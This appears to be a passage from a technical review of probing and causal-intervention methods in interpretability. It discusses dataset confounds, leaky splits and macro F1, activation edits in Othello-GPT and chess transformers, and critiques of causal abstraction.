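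Removing telltale words from prompts can leave other systematic differences between the classes. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that probes for malicious intent fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed, and takes this as evidence that the probes relied on surface features. But a probe with no information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones more than 90% of the time, so the edited prompts must still have differed in some systematic way. The result shows that the probe is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the activations lack information about intent. The study also compares malicious and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary, which avoids the need to delete words.

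### The wording of the prompt

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked how much a probe's score depends on the particular sentences a researcher writes. The probes are meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They use a direction found by subtracting the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the scores of such probes rise or fall with model size.

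Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and used each pair to frame identical tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. With the same description of a test, the correlation was +0.94 when the contrasting prompt described an agent partway through a job and −0.82 when it described a private chat. The results of both earlier studies fall within the range across all 36 pairs.

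Chance differences between examples can't account for most of the variation in the trends, even though a correlation based on four models would normally be too noisy to take seriously. When Noël split the scoring examples in half and estimated the trends separately for each half, the two sets of 36 trends had a correlation of 0.78. Positive and negative trends also both appeared in two other series of models.

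Using more tasks would not have solved the problem. Directions based on different tasks with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those based on different wordings averaged only 0.37. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would require about nine or ten wordings, even on favourable assumptions. A study of described scenes that always uses the same sentence template has also tested only one wording.

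### A board that is mostly empty

When one label is much more common than the others, a probe can reach high accuracy without using the activations. If 900 of 1,000 squares from a game are empty, 50 hold a piece belonging to the player to move ("mine"), and 50 hold an opponent's piece ("yours"), a probe that always predicts "empty" is 90% accurate. Macro F1 computes an F1 score for each label separately and takes the plain average, so the rare labels count as much as "empty".

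| Probe | Accuracy | F1 for "empty" | F1 for "mine" and for "yours" | Macro F1 | Accuracy on occupied squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "empty" | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.32 | 0% |
| Finds every piece but guesses its owner | 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Finds most pieces and usually their owners | 90% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 80% |

The last probe labels 40 of the 50 squares in each occupied group correctly, assigns five to the wrong player and labels five as empty. It also labels 80 empty squares as occupied. It is no more accurate than a probe that always answers "empty", but it has the highest macro F1. However, a probe that cannot tell the two players' pieces apart still gets a macro F1 of 0.67, so it helps to report accuracy on occupied squares as well.

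In Garg's results for Othello, a predictor that received only the move number and the square's location was right 62% of the time, compared with 46% for always choosing the most common label. On occupied squares it was right only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two players.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers across labels. Another option is to balance the labels in the training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this but kept the natural label frequencies in their test data, so their scores still reflect the mix of cases on which the probe would be used.

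### Related examples on both sides of the split

Consecutive positions in a game differ by only a few squares. If a random split puts one in the training data and the next in the test data, the probe can score well by remembering the game. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all positions from a game in the same set. In text data, examples might be grouped by person, story or template.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured how the data split affects probes that detect incorrect answers to questions about scientists. A nonlinear probe on a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.904 when questions were split at random, but 0.765 when all questions about a scientist were kept together. The scores fell from 0.867 to 0.681 for Mistral and from 0.863 to 0.713 for Qwen. Another detection method fell only from 0.917 to 0.908 on Llama, so how much a random split inflates the score depends on the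 method as well as the data.

A leak can also lower the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair, the probe tended to give the test example the label of its near-copy. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, well below chance, and rose to 56% when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a similar leak that reduced accuracy to 21.75%. It also describes one that inflated accuracy to 84.5% because the test set contained exact negatives of training examples.

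A random split can hide a pattern even when it barely changes the median score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probed for belief states, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process generating a sequence. The median R² was 0.986 with a random split, 0.970 when training and test positions came from separate stretches of a sequence, and 0.976 on new sequences. But for one process, the score fell steadily as the researchers raised one of its parameters, and this trend appeared only with the two stricter splits.

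### Checking a dataset step by step

1. List the nuisance variables, meaning anything other than the fact itself that could go along with the label. These include source, length, format, position, telltale words and prompt wording. For a board, add the opening and the latest move.
2. Try to predict the label from these variables alone, using the same data split as for the probe. On the examples that Noël used for scoring, word counts separated the two labels with an AUROC of 0.993, although length alone reached only 0.595. A probe's high score on such data is weak evidence of anything deeper.
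3. Build matched pairs that differ in the label and in as little else as possible. To probe for a knight on a particular square, a researcher could pair positions with the same move number and latest move, only one of which has the knight there. Where exact pairs are impossible, every label should at least occur with every format, as in Devbunova's four groups.
4. Keep related examples in one fold, including both members of each matched pair. Then count the games, people or pairs that appear in both training and test data. The count should be zero.
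5. Test the probe on a shifted distribution, where the shortcut no longer works. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, trains a probe on four types of error and tests it on a fifth. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes for the capabilities that a request requires were 79% accurate on requests with misleading wording, compared with about 62% for text-based classifiers. Garg reports an even clearer case with probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. On comparisons of two numbers, a classifier that used only the text was 97% to 99% accurate, so the probes' success there meant little. When both were trained on those comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier fell to 49%, while the probes reached 97%.

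## Testing use by changing the activations

A probe can beat every baseline and pass every check on its data without showing that the network uses the fact it decodes. Its accuracy measures only a correlation between activations and labels, so it would be the same if the later layers did not use the fact.

To test whether a model uses a state that a probe decodes, a researcher has to change the activations. If the edited activations represent a different state and the remaining layers use that state, the output should change to match it. Othello suits this test because its rules determine the legal moves on any board, even one that no game could produce.

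### Rewriting one square

Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations one square at a time. Suppose a partial game has left a white disc on a square, and the researcher wants the network to continue as if the disc were black. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the moves so far, up to a chosen layer, and take the activation x for the latest move.
2. Apply the nonlinear probe to x and compute the loss L between its output and the desired board. The loss is high at first because the probe still reports a white disc.
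3. Keep the probe's weights fixed and change the activation to reduce the loss: x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the step size. Repeat this until the probe reports the desired board.
4. Put x′ back into the network, compute the next layer, and edit the result in the same way. Continue to the last layer and read off the predicted moves.

Training a probe adjusts its weights to fit the activations, whereas step 3 adjusts the activations to fit the probe. Step 4 is necessary because later layers still use the activations of earlier moves, which represent the original board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after further edits. Editing the last five layers worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers that did not yet represent the board reliably, and starting later left too few layers to work out the new legal moves.

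### Scoring the result

To score an edit, Li and colleagues count the N legal moves on the edited board and take the N moves to which the network assigns the highest probability. The error count is the number of illegal moves among those N (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from them (false negatives).

Suppose black opens at C5 and flips the disc on D5. Black now has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, while white has only E4 and can move to C4, C6 or E6. The researcher then changes E5 from black to white. White can no longer play E6, because no black disc lies between it and E4. White can now play B5 or C3, because each would trap black discs between the disc played and the white disc on E5. The edited board has four legal moves: B5, C3, C4 and C6.

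| Effect of the edit | Network's top four moves | False positives | False negatives | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C4, C6, E6, F6 | E6, F6 | B5, C3 | 4 |
| Partial | C3, C4, C6, E6 | E6 | B5 | 2 |
| Complete | B5, C3, C4, C6 | none | none | 0 |

Both lists have the same length, so every illegal move on the network's list takes the place of a legal one and produces two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per edit therefore means that at most 6% of the edits led to any mistake.

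No legal game reaches the edited board in this example, since black always has four discs and white one after the opening move. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases with reachable boards and 1,000 with unreachable ones. On reachable boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, both scored against the edited board. On unreachable boards, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have stored the right moves for unreachable boards during training, so the later layers must have computed them from the edited activations.

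### Adding a direction

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the linear probe's direction for the desired label, such as "mine on E5", and α sets the strength. The probe's score for that label is the weighted sum p·x. The edit raises the score to p·x + α‖p‖², an increase that the researcher fixes in advance.

The table gives the average number of errors in their tests.

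| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner late in the game | 1.988 | not reported | 0.112 |

Vector addition works about as well as the gradient search, and its success is stronger evidence for a linear representation. The gradient search can find a different change for every activation, which gives it more chances to succeed for reasons unrelated to the board. Vector addition uses the same direction for a given square and label in every game.

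Nanda and colleagues also tested the linear probe for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the probe's direction for one flipped disc should make the network treat that disc as unflipped. This edit reduced errors from 1.686 to 0.486, so the network appears to use this feature too. The edit is less effective than changing the disc's owner directly.

### Erasing a property

The opposite test removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the network performs. The simplest version deletes the probe's direction:

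x′ = x − (p·x / ‖p‖²) p

After the deletion, p·x′ is zero for every input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart. A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, repeats the deletion until linear probes fail and then measures how much worse the network's predictions get. LEACE, a method from 2023, makes a single edit that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the property better than a constant guess, while changing the activations as little as possible. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main finding of amnesic probing, that how well a probe decodes a property need not reflect how much the network's task depends on it.

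Editing a property in the activations tests whether the output follows the new value, while erasing it tests whether the network can do without the removed information. In the car park, a colleague could change the attendant's total from 43 to 50, or tear out the page. If her predictions are just as good without the page, she may never have used it, or she may have a second copy. If they get worse, the page may have contained other notes she needed. A successful edit is harder to explain as accidental damage, because damage would rarely produce exactly the legal moves for the edited board.

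Erasure can also mislead when the researcher chooses the wrong description of the state. Whether a disc is black or white has little linear relation to Othello-GPT's activations, so LEACE would have little to remove. The network would still predict legal moves, and the researcher might conclude that its predictions don't depend on the discs, even though they depend on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move.

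### What a successful edit leaves open

A single activation in Othello-GPT represents the whole board, so an edit to one square may alter others. Li and colleagues added a penalty for changes to the remaining 63 squares, but it did not clearly help. The average in this test was 0.22 errors without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its size. An accidental change to a square also counts as an error only if it affects the legal moves, so their score misses some side effects.

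An edit can also push an activation outside the range that the network normally produces. Researchers can reduce this risk with an interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from a run on another input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) notes that such edits use only values that actual inputs produce, although the copied part may still combine unusually with the rest. Unusual activations are a more serious concern when an edit merely makes a network less accurate, as in the experiments that moved cities away from their true locations. They are less likely to explain why 2,000 Othello edits nearly always led to the correct new moves.

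Choosing an edit's settings by its results can also make the edit look more successful than it is. Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths each time, and Li and colleagues compared starting layers on the same cases they used to report their best result. A fairer test would use separate cases to choose the settings, and would search equally thoroughly for the best settings for edits along random directions. The choice of starting layer can't explain a gap as large as the one between 2.68 and 0.12 errors, but an edit that changed only a few answers would need this control.

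Even a successful edit does not show that the network always relies on the edited representation. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network's output weights gave the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, increasingly often as the game went on. The trend remained when they required only 90% of the squares, or only a minimum set of squares that made each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Yet edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, averaging 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits operate in parallel, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later layers refine it using the board.

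Parallel circuits might also explain why they had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They offer two other explanations: information written by earlier layers remains in the residual stream, and later layers may repair the computation after an edit.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test that allows only one edit. Their network predicts the motion of two colliding objects and summarizes the past in a hidden state of 192 numbers. They edited this state to alter an object's velocity, then let the network predict the next 12 steps without new observations. Edits confined to four dimensions produced the intended trajectories well enough to meet criteria set in advance, but edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity. A similar test for Othello would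 edit the model's representation of the board once and check its legal-move predictions over several later turns.

### Measuring completeness and side effects

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score an edit on completeness, which is how fully it gives the target property its intended value, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, to compare a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.

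*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* computes selectivity from a separate validation probe for a property that should stay the same:

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's probabilities) / (largest possible change)

The change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. Suppose the probe gives a sentence's subject a 90% probability of being singular before an edit to the verb's tense, and 60% afterwards. The change is 0.3 and the largest possible change is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67.

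Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

If the edit to the tense is fully complete, its reliability is 0.8. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these scores to compare four editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its own method, HDMI, had perfect completeness and usually the highest reliability. In one set of tests on grammatical agreement, a method that takes a single gradient step was more selective than HDMI.

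Researchers can use these measures to check whether an edit did what they intended before they interpret its effect. If an incomplete edit leaves the output unchanged, the network may still be using the property. But both scores come from probes, so even a perfectly reliable edit shows only that the probes read the intended values. Researchers must still check the network's output.

### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

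A probe's direction can affect a model's output even when most of the direction's largest components do not. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for whether a statement is true, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompts told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Deleting the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. The table shows what happened when they removed 16 features at a time.

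| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match to the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that best matched the probe moved the probe's score more than three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Listing the features with the largest probe weights would therefore have been a poor way to explain the model's behaviour. Almost every response was still a valid "True" or "False", so garbled output does not explain the changed answers.

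However, the title *Decodability is Not Causality* is stronger than this result supports. The most effective set of features was chosen using only the probe and the features' activity, with no information about the model's sensitivity. It changed nearly as many answers as deleting the whole direction, and shifted the probe's score the most. Much of the apparent gap between what the probe reads and what the model uses therefore came from ranking features by direction and ignoring their activity. The study also covers only one main probe, at one layer of one model.

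In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing evidence for "True" seems to have made the model favour "False" whatever the facts were, so the changed answers do not show that the features control honesty.

### When every network passes

The old problem of probe capacity returns in causal tests that learn which edits to make. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The test uses an alignment map, φ, an invertible function that converts an activation into new coordinates. The researcher reserves some of these coordinates for a variable in the algorithm and then proceeds as follows:

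1. Run the network on two inputs and apply φ to both activations.
2. Copy the reserved coordinates from one to the other, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

The researcher trains φ to make the outputs agree, and then measures the share that agree on test examples.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meets fairly mild conditions. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables and must solve the task. An unrestricted φ can recover the whole input from the activation, carry out the algorithm itself, and produce an activation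 that makes the remaining layers give the desired output. The test therefore succeeds even though the network contributes little more than a way to produce each answer.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a text names two people, describes one of them giving something to the other, and stops just before the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. Among the Pythia language models tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a nonlinear φ, the algorithm could also be aligned with models of 31 and 70 million parameters, and alignment was perfect for models with random weights.

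Restricting φ to linear functions made the test much more informative. For the largest model, linear alignment improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout. But the restricted test is meaningful only if the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because relaxing that assumption leaves no principled limit on how much of the computation the map may perform. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

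Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, such a network implements every algorithm. But they argue that not every such claim explains something. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, which an arbitrary map fitted to known cases usually cannot do. In their example, a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, "same" or "different". If the child uses a general algorithm for comparing relations, the skill should extend from shapes and faces to arrows. Linear maps may be useful because they stay close to how networks process information, but the right restriction on maps could vary between systems.

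One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The learned map failed when the test sentences contained none of the names used to train φ. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can use limited data to learn one that works on new inputs. Testing on new names, boards or kinds of input therefore makes a causal test somewhat informative again, even when the map is nonlinear.

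The Othello edits are less vulnerable to the dilemma than these alignment maps. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained their probes to predict the board, not to change the network's moves. The edits therefore tested the probes on something they weren't trained to do, although the researchers chose a few settings by looking at the results. Vector addition also gives the probe little ability to apply the rules of Othello itself, and the gradient edits worked even on boards that cannot arise in a legal game.

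### Facts kept for later moves

The network may not need every decodable square for its next prediction. Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of a chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal mattered most, and others usually had little effect. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about strategy. But changing one square at a time can miss some uses. If a move traps discs along two lines, breaking one line leaves the move legal, so the prediction may not change even if the network uses both.

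Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask why a network represents squares that have no effect on the next move. They identify three ways training can encourage a feature at a given position. The feature may help predict the next token directly. It may help predict later tokens, because later positions can read it through attention, which they call pre-caching. Or the network may compute it only because the same weights operate at every position and the feature is useful at some others.

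Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer Othello network and called an occupied square useful if changing its owner would change the set of legal next moves. Linear probes read the useful squares better than the useless ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They then repeated the training run and measured how much each influence moved the network towards its final representation of the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, with positive values for influences that helped to form that representation.

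| Influence | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Preparing for later moves | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Sharing weights across positions | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Predicting the next move had no clear effect on the representation of useless squares, but the other two influences did affect it. A probe can therefore decode a square that plays no part in the current prediction.

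Rofin and colleagues also trained a "myopic" network, whose training did not reward preparing for later moves. Later positions could still use earlier activations through attention, but errors in later predictions could not adjust those activations during training. Linear probes recovered the board much less accurately from this network. It also trained less stably and was worse at predicting moves than the ordinary network, so the lower probe scores may partly reflect a weaker model. The measurements of each influence avoid this problem because they come from ordinary training, but they cover only one run and 16 central squares.

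A feature with no effect on the next token may still affect later ones. To measure this in the language model Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time at a single position, then divided the total change in the later predictions by the change in the next one. The ratio was 0.002 for a feature related to web-page scripts and stylesheets, and more than 13,000 for one related to class and method definitions in code. An experiment that measured only the change in the next prediction would have missed nearly all of the second feature's effect.

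## Chess models: conflicting evidence on whether the decoded board is used

Editing the decoded board in an Othello network changed the network's moves as the rules require. In chess, some experiments repeat this result in networks trained on human games, but other measurements suggest that a network's moves hardly depend on the board a probe decodes.

### Moves as evidence of a board

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested a chess network without probes. They wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, such as e2e4, without naming the piece. A prompt that ends with a starting square therefore tests whether the network tracks which piece is there. After "f1", for example, the network must predict a diagonal move if the piece is a bishop and an L-shaped move if it is a knight. *Tracking World States with Language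 Models* also evaluates a model by the legal moves it predicts.

These tests can show that a network represents where the pieces are, but they can't show how it produces the right moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks to output the full position after every move, so any board they represent is not implicit.

### Removing a piece

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines the internal activations of networks trained on chess games. Nanda and colleagues had obtained poor results on an Othello network trained on human games, and Karvonen suspected that it had been trained on too few. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as the Othello network had. The networks read each game one character at a time and predicted the next character.

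For each square, a linear probe predicted one of 13 classes: empty, or one of six piece types for either player. Karvonen trained separate probes for white's and black's turns, which avoids the problem with colour labels in Othello. The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares, or about one error every four boards, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

He then found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations at several layers, leaving the input moves unchanged. He sampled five moves from the network in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal, both on the original board and on the board without the piece. The table gives the percentage of legal moves.

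| Network | Board used for scoring | No edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | original | 99.9 | 85.4 |
| 16 layers | piece removed | 40.5 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers | original | 99.8 | 81.8 |
| 8 layers | piece removed | 41.0 | 90.4 |

Without an edit, the networks score about 41% on the board with the piece removed because they usually move the missing piece. An edit could fix most of these errors by discouraging moves from that square, even if the network didn't treat the square as empty.

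The scores on the original board help to rule this out. After the edit, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal with the piece gone, but only 85.4% were legal with the piece still there. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone, as when a queen moves onto the vacated square, and discouraging moves by one piece would not produce these. Before the edit, at most 0.1% of the network's moves could have been of this kind.

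The edits also had side effects. In one example, deleting the pawn on c2 made the probe's readout of the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each move, at least one produced a legal move in about 98% of cases. This is an upper bound, because he chose the strength after seeing the result.

### A direction for playing strength

Human games also contain information that random games lack, such as how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with Elo ratings below 1550 from those with ratings above 2050. It was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained one.

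To edit skill, he subtracted the network's average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from its average in 2,000 games by strong players. He then added the resulting vector to the network's activations, or subtracted it, and had the network play 5,000 games against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. From positions reached by 20 random moves, adding it raised the rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, and an edit based on the probe's direction raised it to 42.2%.

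General damage to the network could explain a lower win rate, but it is difficult to explain a higher one that way. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network continues the game as a weak player would. In support of this, the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The higher win rate shows that a direction representing skill affects play, but it doesn't establish whether the network uses the positions of the pieces.

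### A larger test, and a misleading comparison

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, also removed pieces that the network was about to move. They trained a network with 12 layers and 768-entry activations on 94 million human games. Its moves were legal 99.9% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the network of Toshniwal and colleagues.

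Over nearly 500,000 edits with linear probes, the network gave an average total probability of 88.8% to tokens that could be part of a legal move on the edited board. The probe's direction left the network's first choice unchanged in only 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length.

Davis and colleagues also made edits with probes built on sparse autoencoder features. They report success rates of 88% for linear probes and 41% for autoencoders, but these figures are average probabilities, not the share of edits that worked. The network also scored 41.0% on the edited boards when its activations were unchanged, so the autoencoder edits did almost nothing. Davis and colleagues think that an autoencoder, which learns only to reconstruct activations, may combine unrelated pieces and squares in one feature. Since linear edits worked on the same network, the failure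 of the autoencoder edits is no evidence that the network ignores the decoded board.

Their score counts single tokens, so a network could do well just by avoiding the deleted piece's square. One of their examples is harder to explain this way. After the moves e2e4 and d7d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to white's e4 pawn capturing the pawn on d5. They edited black's pawns so that the one on d5 was back on d7 and the one on e7 had advanced to e5, leaving white's e4 pawn with no legal move. The network then gave that pawn a negligible probability and the d2 pawn 76%. They hadn't edited either white pawn, so the network must have taken black's pawns into account, at least in this position.

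### Games built to force an illegal move

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a network sound if its most probable move is legal after every legal game that hasn't ended. A single counterexample shows that a network isn't sound, so they built opponents that search for one.

The experiment used 24 networks, trained on six collections of games with four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games, and the other three contained games played by people or chess engines. Some networks were trained only to predict the next token, and others were also trained to spread their probability over all legal continuations. Half of the networks were trained jointly with a linear board probe.

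In each test, the network played black after one of 1,000 ten-move openings from its training data. The opponent, playing white, always made legal moves and succeeded if the network replied with an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The strongest opponent played the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another opponent played the move after which the probe's error was largest.

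The table gives percentages for four networks trained to predict the next token. "Pieces decoded" is the probe's accuracy on squares that hold a piece or that the probe labels as holding one. The last three columns show how often each opponent succeeded.

| Training | Legal moves in ordinary games | Pieces decoded | Random opponent | Opponent that misleads the probe | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
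| 10 million random games | 99.9 | 88.1 | 67.3 | 54.1 | 97.2 |
| The same, with the probe | 99.9 | 100.0 | 69.9 | 52.8 | 97.6 |
| 16 million human games | 99.9 | 91.8 | 10.7 | about 6 | about 39 |
| The same, with the probe | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 | about 5 | about 35 |

None of the 24 networks was sound. The strongest opponent succeeded in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. The network trained on human games seems more robust, but it did much worse after unfamiliar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity began its games with 60 random moves, the strongest opponent's success rate rose from about 39% to 86%. They found a similar pattern in another 24 networks with a different transformer architecture.

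Some of these failures have little to do with the positions of pieces. In about half of the strongest opponent's successes against the network trained on 10 million random games, the network falsely announced that the game had ended. Many networks trained to predict all legal moves also broke down after about 150 moves, the length of the longest training games.

More importantly, an unsound network may still use its decoded board. Its illegal moves could come from applying the rules correctly to a board with one wrong square, or from misapplying them to a correct board. Balogh and Jelasity note that only attempts to move a nonexistent piece or an opponent's piece clearly point to a wrong board. The most common mistakes were different, such as moving a blocked piece, jumping over pieces or castling illegally. The case that the network doesn't use the decoded board therefore has to rest on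 their three other arguments.

### The case against the decoded board

If a network chose its moves from the decoded board, misleading the probe should also cause illegal moves. The opponent that tried to mislead the probe greatly increased the probe's errors, but in all four networks in the table it caused illegal moves less often than random play did. Few of the illegal moves it did cause would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, only 14% and 19% in the two networks trained without the probe. In several networks trained on 500,000 games, about half would have been legal on that board.

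This argument assumes that the probe's errors are also the network's errors. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, where the network may no longer keep the board in a form that is easy to decode. The probe trained afterwards on the network for human games got 91.8% of pieces right, while one trained together with the network got nearly all of them right. The lower figure may therefore reflect how the last layer stores the board more than how well the network tracks it. An opponent that looks for positions where such a probe fails may find positions that the network handles correctly.

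Training the networks with the probe is a more direct test. It made the board almost perfectly decodable but hardly affected how often the strongest opponent succeeded. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the probe works independently of the part of the network that predicts moves. The result shows that a decodable board is not enough for legal play. But a network that already computed the board in its middle layers could satisfy the probe by copying it more clearly to the last layer, where no later layer could use it. We would then expect little improvement even if the network relied on the earlier copy.

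The remaining argument concerns gradients. For each last-layer activation x, Balogh and Jelasity computed two directions:

g_B = the gradient of the board probe's loss with respect to x

g_NT = the gradient of the move predictor's loss with respect to x

Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to x would increase that loss fastest. If the probe and the move predictor relied on the same part of the activation, we might expect their gradients to point in similar directions. The average cosine distance between the gradients (1 minus their cosine similarity) was between 0.966 and 1.000 in all 24 networks, so they were almost orthogonal. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the two tasks use independent parts of the activation.

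But nearly all pairs of directions in a large space are almost orthogonal. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

1/√768 ≈ 0.036

The reported averages correspond to similarities between 0 and 0.034. The average similarity for random directions over 10,000 games would be much closer to zero than 0.034, so many of the networks seem to have a slight alignment. This alignment is too small to suggest that the move predictor reads the board from the last layer. However, we don't know how large the similarity would be in a network that had used the board in earlier layers, because by the last layer it might represent its chosen move along directions unrelated to those for the pieces.

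### Why the layer matters

The gradient and probe measurements were all taken after the last layer, when the network only has to rescale the activation and turn it into scores for the next token. Changing the encoded board at that point is too late to affect how the earlier layers work out the prediction.

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer network one layer at a time. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal with the piece removed, and the difference in percentage points from the 41.0% he found without an edit.

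| Layer edited | Legal moves | Difference from no edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

Editing only after the fifth layer worked almost as well as editing several layers, but editing only after the eighth and last layer made almost no difference. A researcher who had edited only the last layer would have concluded that this network doesn't use its internal board. Edits to the first two layers made the moves worse, presumably because they damaged the activation before the network had computed the board.

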